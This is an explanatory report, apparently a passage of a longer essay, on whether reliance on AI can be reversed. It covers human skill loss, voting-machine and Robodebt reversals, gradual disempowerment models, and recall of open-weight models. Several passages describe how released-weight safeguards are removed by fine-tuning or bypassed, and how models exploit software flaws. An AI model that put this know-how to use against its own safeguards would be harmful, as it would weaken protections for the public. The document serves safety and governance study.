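Airlines have long experience of keeping people in practice at work that a machine normally does. In the United States an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Pilots who haven't must make them under supervision or in an approved simulator before they fly passengers again. Since 2019 airline training has also had to include departures and arrivals flown by hand. In safety alerts in 2013 and 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary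 flights too when the workload is low, but the alerts are only advice.

Studies of pilots suggest that recent practice matters. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots make an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The pilots had not been assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

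Pilots who rely on automation may lose other skills more than hand-flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well enough, though they were a little rusty. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, caseworkers who spent one day a week typing up decisions by hand might still lose the judgement that AI has taken over, such as deciding which of two conflicting documents to believe. They need to practise making those judgements.

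Neither study tested the rules, so it is unclear how much practice is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulations, with *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full skill. Requiring two-fifths raised it only to 0.528. Pilots manage with much less practice, perhaps because simulators pack many rare emergencies into a few hours and flying skills fade slowly.

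The results from the Polish clinics suggest that regular practice may not be enough to preserve skills. After the AI arrived, doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, yet detection fell. If the fall was due to deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it. If it was due to a lapse in attention, more practice may not help either, and checking the doctors' unaided results might work better.

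People also cheat when they are told to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. They had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to stop it. An employer with a weekly AI-free day would probably need to block the tools, not just ask people not to use them.

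Practising without AI can also put patients at risk. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, though one randomised trial in routine care found no benefit. If the meta-analysis is right, a patient examined on a day when the doctor practises unaided is more likely to go home with an undetected adenoma. Doctors could avoid this by practising on old recordings, or by examining the patient unaided first and having AI check the video before the patient leaves.

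### Skills that are not worth keeping

If people tried to keep every skill alive, they would waste time practising obsolete tasks instead of learning useful ones. Hardly anyone regrets that accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that people and AI together are often more capable than people were before, and that experience with earlier technologies mostly counts against fears of general decline.

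Park and colleagues tested this reply by giving their simulated people two skills. When AI took over one and people put all the time they saved into the other, their total capability rose slightly, but when AI became good at both, both skills collapsed. In the model, calculators are safe because they replace one narrow skill and leave people plenty of others to move to. How far this applies to AI depends on whether people will still do some work better than AI does, which looks less certain each year.

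Even then, a skill may not be worth much to anyone. The case for keeping it is stronger if people would need it during a failure or to tell whether the AI is right. People can notice that a calculator's battery is dead without knowing long division, but a programmer who can't find errors has no independent way to check code that an AI wrote. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors.

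The training arithmetic also suggests that a society can keep a skill without employing everyone who used to have it. At the wages in the earlier example, 40 practising caseworkers would cost the benefits agency about $2.4 million a year, compared with more than $23 million for 400. They could decide real claims, including a sample that the AI has already decided, so the agency would learn how often they and the AI disagree.

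## Can authority handed to AI be taken back, and can institutions be rebuilt?

Forty practising caseworkers could not take back the benefits agency's work if the law still required the agency to follow the AI's decisions. Parliament or a court would first have to end that requirement, which might take a single vote or ruling. The agency would then have to become an institution that can decide claims well without the AI, and the legal change would provide almost nothing it needs to do that.

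| What the agency needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Trained staff | Claims pile up |
| Records that people can follow | Caseworkers can't tell why the AI refused an earlier claim |
| Procedures that suit human speed | Deadlines written for the AI make every decision late |
| A budget for wages | The agency goes back to AI when money runs short |
| Public trust | People dispute correct decisions as well as wrong ones |
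| A body that hears complaints and can demand evidence | Mistakes stay hidden, or nobody has to correct them |

The best evidence on how such reversals go comes from older public systems, which were electronic or automated but did not use modern AI.

### Voting machines in the Netherlands and Germany

By 2006 almost all Dutch towns voted by machine, including 96% of the 288 municipalities studied in *Stemmachines beïnvloeden verkiezingsuitkomst niet* (Allers and Kooreman, 2007) for that year's council elections. That autumn a small group of activists took some machines apart. On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, they showed on national television that anyone with access to a machine could swap its program chips and make it miscount. They also showed that someone nearby could pick up radio signals from its display and learn how people were voting.

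According to Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, the minister suspended one make of machine, which served about 10% of voters, three weeks before the election. Some districts got spare machines of the other make, and others used paper. Jacobs sat on one of the government's advisory commissions, so this is partly an insider's account.

Within a year, an Amsterdam court decertified the remaining machines, on 1 October 2007, according to *Netherlands* (2013) by NDI, an American institute that supports elections abroad. The regulation that had allowed voting machines ended on 21 October.

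Deciding what should replace them took longer. The government first wanted a machine that would print each voter's choice on a paper ballot. A prototype with a metal shield against eavesdropping weighed almost 100 kilograms, and every printer would have needed its own test at least every two years. In May 2008 the interior ministry ended the plan and told parliament that voting would in principle stay on paper (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2008). Parliament then rejected a plan to let poll workers enter the paper votes into a counting machine.

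The Dutch could go back to paper ballots largely because counting them takes many people but little training, and only for a night or two. One of the commissions found that the government had too little expertise of its own and depended too much on outside companies to run elections. That weakness had caused the trouble, but the government didn't have to fix it, because paper ballots made most of the expertise unnecessary. An agency that took back benefit decisions from AI would still need the expertise to make them.

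Hand counting has continued ever since. In 2023 several municipalities suspended a count because the counters were exhausted, although a national campaign that year brought in so many volunteers that some places had waiting lists. The 2023 parliamentary election cost about €93 million in total, according to AEF's *Kosten voor kiezen* (2024). Counting by machine would probably cost more than hand counting. *MKBA Elektronisch stemmen tellen* (van Doorn, Dümmer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the interior ministry, estimated that counting machines in every polling station would cost €201.7 million over eight years and save €16.9 million. The study also cites a survey in which about 90% of respondents thought the 2023 election had been fair.

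Some side effects of the voting machines could outlast them. The machines were expensive, so municipalities that bought them often closed polling stations. Allers and Kooreman found that the number of polling stations per 1,000 voters fell from 0.90 to 0.77 between the council elections of 1994 and 2006. Withdrawing approval for the machines did not in itself reopen any polling stations.

In Germany, about 2 million people voted on machines from the same Dutch company, Nedap, in the 2005 federal election. Two citizens challenged the use of the machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) upheld their main point, that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. The Nedap machines did not allow that. Germany could go back to paper for that September's election because the great majority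 of its voters had never stopped using it.

DW's *E-Voting Judgment* (2009) reported that the judges let the 2005 result stand because there was no evidence of errors. By the time of the ruling, the parliament elected in 2005 had been making laws for more than three years, and annulling the election would have put all of those laws in doubt. A court can ban the future use of a method much more easily than it can undo decisions people have already made with it.

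### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to repair individual decisions. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over time. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits. The system then calculated a debt that the person did not owe.

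A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The following year the government agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. A royal commission, an inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses, reported in 2023. The claimants concluded from the new evidence that their settlement had been unfair and appealed, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

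On 23 June 2026, a court approved the second settlement, which added A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to those who want an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government will also pay up to A$60 million to administer the settlement, or about 13 cents for every dollar of compensation.

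Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation for Robodebt at A$2.4 billion. The money returned what people had wrongly paid, but it could not undo the other harms. The royal commission found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides. Not everyone will receive the new compensation, because people had to register by May 2026, and those harmed most may well have been among the least able to fill in another government form.

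Without the royal commission, there would probably have been no further settlement. A right to complain is much less useful if people can't see how the system reached its decisions or what officials knew about it.

### Horizon

The British Post Office still uses Horizon, the branch accounting software at the centre of its scandal. ICL and Fujitsu built the system, which was introduced in 1999. Faults in it made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran branches. Many of them went to prison or lost their savings. More than 60 people died before they got justice, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

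In May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions of hundreds of sub-postmasters, but the Post Office still had no replacement for Horizon, the software that runs its branches. The trade paper Asian Trader reports in *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* that the Post Office began looking for new suppliers in 2012 and has since spent more than £600 million on extending the Horizon contract. According to the paper, the Post Office also tried to build its own system, due by March 2024 at a cost of £200 million, but gave up after the likely cost rose to as much as £2 billion.

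The Post Office has again extended its contract with Fujitsu for the Horizon software, to 31 March 2027, for £41 million. It has since hired Accenture to take over running Horizon, so the software will stay in use for a while under a new operator. A government spokesperson told The London Economic that past under-investment "can’t be rectified overnight".

Horizon served both as a set of accounts and as evidence against the people who used it. Parliament and the courts overturned most of the convictions that relied on it, but it stayed in use for accounting. This reversed what was arguably its more important role, since an accounting error does far less damage when nobody goes to prison for it. But the reversal came too late for people who had already served their sentences or had died.

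### Has any government taken work back from AI?

As of December 2026, no government seems to have publicly taken a whole decision-making job back from AI and rehired the people the AI had replaced. The Pentagon removed Claude but moved the work to other models. London comes closer, though with simpler technology. Van Doorn and colleagues report that the city had counted votes by machine since 2000 and returned to hand counting for its 2024 election, partly to save money.

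No government department is yet known to have rebuilt itself after relying on AI. This may be because few governments have used AI long enough both to regret it and to lose their old staff. Some may also have dropped AI systems without announcing it.

### Why states have needed people

In each of these cases the state still depended on people for nearly everything else. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence, and for states their argument runs as follows:

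1. States need people's taxes, work and cooperation. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.
2. This need gives people influence, whether or not they can vote. A ruler who wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights.
3. AI could come to supply much of the revenue, administration and armed force that people supply now.
4. The state would then lose less by neglecting people or taking away their rights.
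5. People who wanted to reverse this would have less to withhold.

Some evidence for the fourth step comes from "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. They need less tax money from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But oil states differ from other states in many ways, and all of them have still needed human soldiers and officials.

An invented example shows how the fifth step works. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a month-long general strike costs it about 5% of its annual revenue. If revenue from AI companies' profits replaces most of that money and wage taxes fall to 10% of the total, the same strike costs the government less than 1%. The strikers still lose a month's pay. If AI also keeps the trains and hospitals running, the government can wait for the strike to end.

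Losing the leverage that people get from their economic importance would be harder to reverse than any single delegation of authority to AI. A parliament can repeal a law that lets an AI system decide visa applications. But people would lose their economic importance through thousands of separate decisions by companies and agencies, most of them lawful and sensible, so there would be no single law to repeal. To restore it, a country would have to make itself depend on human work again, at great expense, while its rivals did not.

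Any authority handed to AI later would also be harder to take back, because taxpayers, strikers and officials could no longer force a government to drop a bad system.

### Can rights survive without economic need?

People already keep many rights without being economically useful. Pensioners vote and own property, and governments work hard to please them. A disabled person who has never had a job can sue the state and win. The people harmed by Robodebt were on benefits, so they had about as little economic power as anyone in Australia, yet the courts and a public inquiry helped them get billions of dollars back. In Germany, two citizens ended the use of the country's voting machines by appealing to a constitutional principle, without having to threaten a strike.

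Norway also complicates the leverage argument. It has earned enormous sums from oil and remained one of the world's most stable democracies, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Strong institutions may also survive independent income from AI.

But all these people live in states that still need most of their population. Many pensioners have children who work, and workers expect to draw pensions themselves. Norway's government may depend less on its citizens' taxes than other governments do, but it still needs them as nurses, engineers and police officers. Judges can protect a weak minority because their rulings are carried out by officials and police who belong to the society that the law protects. These cases don't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

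Property may not be a secure substitute for work either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite a warning that people who can't compete with AI might become too weak to defend their property rights. (Still, the aristocrats mostly kept their houses. Losing power is not the same as losing everything.)

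The objection does show that rights have supports besides economic need, such as habit, belief and the self-interest of officials who want courts to protect them too. These could last for generations. But rights would then depend on whoever enforces them, so it would matter a great deal whether the enforcers were still humans who could refuse an unlawful order. Replacing clerks with AI seems much less dangerous to rights than replacing judges, police and soldiers.

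### The reversibility threshold

The "reversibility threshold" in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is an attempt to say when an institution has delegated so much that it could no longer justify the cost of rebuilding. The paper models capacity, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends, with one main equation:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δ*D* − α)

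*D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and δ, set at 0.08, is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating everything. α, set at 0.09, is an extra loss in years when people leave their capacity unused. An institution that delegates everything and leaves its capacity unused therefore loses 17% of it a year, and half in less than four years. With these settings, the institution reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Other settings give times from 8 to 50 years.

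The equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise. Much of what the model is meant to show is therefore already built into its assumptions. The equation also can't produce the recovery that *Policy myopia* reports for its full set of reforms.

If the institution trains enough people each year to restore 5% of full capacity, its capacity no longer falls towards zero. Even if it delegates everything and loses 17% of its remaining capacity a year, it settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 29% of full capacity. We should be able to use the threshold to judge whether an institution can recover from that level.

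The paper's check against real data gives its argument little support. It reports that US federal spending on prevention, such as planning and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. It describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent roughly $2.7 trillion that year, so the share was about 6%. Even a correct figure would show only what the government chose to fund, not what its staff could no longer do.

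The threshold is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well an institution makes decisions without AI, how quickly that ability declines as it delegates more, and how much it costs to rebuild from different starting points. They would also need to know how much governments are willing to pay, because the threshold depends on that as much as on skill, and to study cases on both sides of the threshold, including institutions that tried to rebuild and failed.

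*Policy myopia* proposes some indicators, such as how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge the AI's recommendations. Challenges may become rarer because officials can no longer spot mistakes or because the AI makes fewer of them, and testing officials without AI would show which is happening.

### Expiry dates

If a delegation of authority has an expiry date, its supporters must win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents must win one to end it. This should make the authority easier to take back when a legislature is divided or busy, or when the company that sells the system has a strong lobby.

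Renewal can easily become routine. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Germany's rules required the government to reauthorise voting machines before each election. The interior ministry authorised the Nedap machines in August 2005 while refusing to publish the test reports, which it said contained company secrets. Their use ended because of a court ruling rather than because an authorisation expired.

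Expiry dates are weakest when no replacement is available. The Post Office's Horizon contract was due to end in March 2025, then in March 2026, and is now due to end in March 2027. Each time, the Post Office could either extend it or close its branches. A supplier knows that a legislature in that position has no real choice about renewing.

An expiry date would therefore work better if renewal required proof that the institution could manage without the system. The benefits agency might have to show that its staff had run one regional office without AI for a month, and publish the backlog and error rate. Someone outside the agency should judge the result, since the agency has an interest in passing. This would still be only a partial defence. Kulveit and colleagues describe limits on AI mostly as "stopgaps", because the incentive to get round them grows as the AI becomes more useful.

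### Parallel human review

With parallel review, people decide some of the same cases as the AI. Norway does something similar in its elections, where officials use scanners alongside a hand count. Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that a full hand count next to a full machine count would protect Dutch elections from both hacking and human error. But this would take more work than counting by hand alone, so it would not relieve the shortage of counters that made machines attractive.

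Reviewing only a sample takes fewer staff, but the right sample size depends on what the review is for. In the invented benefits agency, two caseworkers could check 2,400 of the AI's 480,000 decisions a year. If the AI gets 2% wrong and the caseworkers are always right, they would find about 48 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The agency would then know whether it had a problem, but two people could hardly take the work back. Forty caseworkers could decide 48,000 claims a year, a tenth of the total, and could also train others.

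The reviewers should decide each claim before they see the AI's answer, or they may simply agree with it. They also need the power to change the outcome, or their work could make the AI's decisions look more legitimate than they are.

Review is also easy to cut, because in a good year reviewers seem to find very little. *Policy myopia* proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that do such long-term work, which legislators could change only by a supermajority. This would protect reviewers from a government looking for quick savings, but it would also make them very hard to remove if the AI became so accurate that the reviewers made most of the remaining mistakes.

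## Can released model weights be recalled?

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights has to deal with copies on other people's computers, and usually doesn't know whose, whereas an agency that takes work back from AI has to change its own computers, rules and staff. Google, for example, could shut down Gemma on its own website but not on other people's laptops. Developers face the same limit when they only want to fix a model or stop one user.

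| Problem | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous fault | The developer fixes it for everyone | The developer publishes a new version, and each holder decides whether to install it |
| Someone uses it for fraud | The developer may notice and close the account | The developer sees nothing |
| The developer wants all use to end | It switches the service off | It can stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working |

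Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't make an open model closed again. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.

### Takedowns

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites where developers publish them, mainly Hugging Face. A site can delete its own copy in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes such removal as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, who may not know where else to look. Someone more determined can get the file from another site or from anyone who saved it.

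Hosting sites can also ban versions altered for harmful purposes. But a moderator first has to recognise an altered model, which may have a new name, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original often get lost when people upload their own versions.

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours. They had "accidentally missed" the safety tests that Microsoft requires before release, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. Several people had already downloaded the model and then put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

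OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft took it down. After the takedown, OctoAI kept the model available, labelled as experimental, and published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Nvidia bought OctoAI later that year and closed its service, which ended one way of using WizardLM-2 but did not affect the copies on other people's disks.

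Microsoft had little reason to chase the copies of WizardLM-2. The model was adapted from one that the French company Mistral had already released, so it probably added little danger. Microsoft had also published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives people a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy it.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the model kept spreading through file-sharing networks.

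A similar withdrawal happened in July 2026. Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a small model for making and editing images, under a licence that lets anyone copy it. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) announced the release on 22 July. By about 30 July the official copy was gone from Hugging Face, and the reason isn't clear. On the same site, M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* provides a copy downloaded before the removal, which M-vdBerg warns has no safety review or support. The model needs about 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive home graphics card can provide. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* provides the files repackaged for a popular image-making program, including a compressed version.

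Both models were taken down quickly, which probably left fewer copies and made them harder to find, but copies of both survived. We can't tell from either case what would happen if a government treated a model as seriously dangerous and searched for copies.

### How close are open models to the best closed ones?

Recall would matter less if open-weight models were years behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open model on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

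Other measures give similar delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average at about four months. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported a lag of about a year on one index, so either the gap has narrowed or the measures differ. (All of them compare models that people can use, and the leading companies have better ones that they haven't released.)

When a closed model turns out to be dangerously good at something, its developer can restrict it while defenders prepare for an open model that can do the same. At the current pace, defenders should expect to have only a few months to prepare.

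### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its model less dangerous before releasing its weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as training went on, which Moonshot had not intended. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

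It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real programs such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to exploit each flaw and run code of its own choosing. The released version succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals.

The removals therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very good at hacking. Moonshot's previous model, K3, had scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the score rose by about 48 percentage points between models, instead of the roughly 57 it would have risen without the removals. A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could get much of the missing ability from that model.

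Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company argues that capability should spread gradually, and that open models help defenders check old software that seldom gets a security review. Both arguments have some merit, but under this rule, what Moonshot may publish depends on what other companies have already released. If a closed company launches a more dangerous model in January, Moonshot could publish a similar one in April without breaking its rule. The closed company could still withdraw its model after an attack, while Moonshot couldn't recall the copies that others had downloaded.

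Bengio and colleagues discuss judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do. They warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together raise the total a great deal.

### Leaving knowledge out before release

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The developer has to find faults before release and build any protection into the weights themselves. Most safeguards work poorly once the weights are released. Developers usually add them near the end of training by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can remove these safeguards. Filters that run alongside the model offer even less protection, because users can leave them out.

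O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on all the data, and for the others they first filtered out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

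The filter first used a simple program to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The stricter version dropped all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small AI model read the flagged documents during the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

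O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats. The questions are harmless and stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did badly on them but matched the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted the researchers' attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, over up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

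This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models saw in training, and someone with more money could train them for longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. Other safeguards reduced this problem, but none that the researchers tried withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small, and a larger one might infer some of what the filter removed.

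Filtering did much more here than for Kimi, and one reason is probably timing. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on a model it had already trained, and removed security material only from the later stages. The subjects also differ. A developer can leave out many facts about pathogens and still have a good general assistant. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, so it is hard to make a model excellent at programming without also making it fairly good at hacking. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know in general which training material produces which ability.

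Developers can also try to make a model dangerous and test how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, and reported that even the versions it had deliberately trained for harm stayed below its threshold for high risk. Such tests are worth doing, but a developer's failure to make a model dangerous doesn't prove that nobody else will succeed. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

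### Staged release

A developer can delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights by first giving access to a small group and then to more people. Z.AI used this kind of staged release for its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Selected security specialists tested the model under controlled conditions, other users then got access to a hosted version, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

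A developer can cancel a release until the weights are published, and even a short delay gives others time to examine the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The model had launched on 16 July, and its weights were due by 27 July. Eleven days is very little time for a thorough evaluation, and it isn't obvious that the model's developer, Moonshot, would have cancelled an advertised release if the testers had found something alarming.

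The early stages of a staged release work best if outsiders use the model on the developer's machines. Meta also meant to limit LLaMA's release, but it sent researchers the weights, and one of them leaked the file. *Beyond the Binary* proposes requiring evidence that the developer can manage the risks before each further step towards openness. At present, a careful developer may delay a model it considers too dangerous to release while a competitor freely publishes a similar one.

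### Recall orders and deletion orders

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall concerns what people already have. The Act defines recall for AI systems, though not for models on their own, as a measure "aiming to achieve" their return or to disable them. That wording is sensible, since a provider of downloadable weights can only promise to try. The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered such a recall yet, so nobody knows how much effort it would accept as enough. It might require a company to remove its own download page, ask hosting sites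 to delete copies, and write to every known business customer.

American regulators have gone further in one respect by ordering companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built with photos from users it had misled. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2023, and also had to tell other companies holding its customers' images to delete the images and anything they had built with them.

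These orders punish the misuse of data, so a model trained on lawfully obtained text could be extremely dangerous without giving the FTC this reason to act. The companies had also kept their models largely to themselves, so the regulator knew whom to order. If Everalbum had first released its models on Hugging Face, it could have complied with the order by destroying its own copies while thousands of others kept using theirs.

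Both kinds of order work only on people and companies that the authorities can identify. Licences have the same weakness. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used one anyway.

A recall that only law-abiding people obey could do harm. Suppose a hospital's security team uses an open model to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network, and criminals use the same model to attack that network. If the team deletes its copy and the criminals keep theirs, the hospital is worse off. A regulator would need to make sure defenders had a replacement before ordering them to delete the model.

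### Does the harm last as long as the files?

The files from a popular release will probably exist for as long as anyone wants them, but there are two reasons to expect the release to do less harm over time.

The largest models are expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 trillion bytes when stored compactly at half a byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 billion bytes, so just loading the model would take 18 of them. A cluster of 16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Newer chips hold more, so fewer would be needed, but running the model is still far beyond a home computer. Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse from models this size to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

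Many people without such machines pay a company that has them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March. Companies like this are easy to identify and subject to the law. A government could order them to stop running a particular model, much as it could order a data centre to close, and a large share of the model's use could end within days. The files would survive, but mostly only people with their own hardware could still use them.

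This wouldn't work for smaller models, which are now quite good. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best open model of any size was three points behind the leading closed one in September 2026. The best that could run on one server was ten points behind, and the best that could run on a single chip was 23 behind. Running a model of any given ability also keeps getting cheaper. The lowest price for using a model roughly as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Cost therefore limits the use of large models only for a time, and somebody can also compress a large model or train a small one to imitate it.

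Models also go out of date. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the most famous open model of early 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but people, presumably including criminals, switch quickly when a better model is free.

An old model becomes less dangerous only if defences have improved since its release. Software defences often do improve. By 2029, people with better tools will probably have found and fixed most of the flaws that a 2026 model can find, although many organisations are slow to install fixes. Human bodies can't be updated the way software can, so advice that would help someone make a pathogen in 2026 might be just as useful ten years later unless vaccines, monitoring and checks on DNA orders have improved.

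Nobody seems to have measured whether harmful use of a model declines as it ages. Police and security companies could help by recording which models are used in the crimes they investigate and how old those models are. For now, a release is probably best described as irreversible for the files but partly reversible in its effects. Verbruggen's distinction between how long an impact lasts and how hard it is to revoke fits this case well. Even if every copy were recalled, other developers would still know how to train a similar model.

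### What users gain from a model that nobody can recall

The developer's loss of control benefits the user. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it for as long as it has machines to run it, even if the supplier raises prices or stops maintaining that version. The hospital can also keep its patients' records in the building.

Open weights have made AI available to people large companies were unlikely to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on their phones. Researchers can inspect an open model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments. Someone is more likely to find a fault when more outsiders can examine the model, though no one is obliged to look for one.

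Open weights can make some other changes easier to reverse. If auditors want to know why a benefits agency's AI refused a claim three years ago, they may need to run the same model on the same file, which they can do if the agency saved a copy of the weights. If the agency instead rented a hosted model that the supplier has since retired, the auditors may have only the decision and whatever records the agency kept.

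Running a model independently takes money and staff. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, 27% named high computing costs as a difficulty with open models, the most common answer, and open models reached everyday use less often than closed ones. An agency with its own copy needs staff who can maintain it. The agency also has to install safety fixes itself, and nobody will force it to do so.

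It might be possible to recall future weights. Tse and colleagues describe early research into encrypting weights so that they run only on approved chips and only with a key. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. If it did, whoever held the keys could disable a dangerous model everywhere, but could also cut off a hospital that had missed a payment or a newspaper that had displeased a government. Users would have good reason to ask who held the keys and whether withdrawing them required a court's approval.

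## Can knowledge be withdrawn, or the public record restored?

Recalling a model would not withdraw the knowledge of how to train another. The best-known argument that something can be uninvented, contrary to what most people assume, concerns nuclear weapons.

### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

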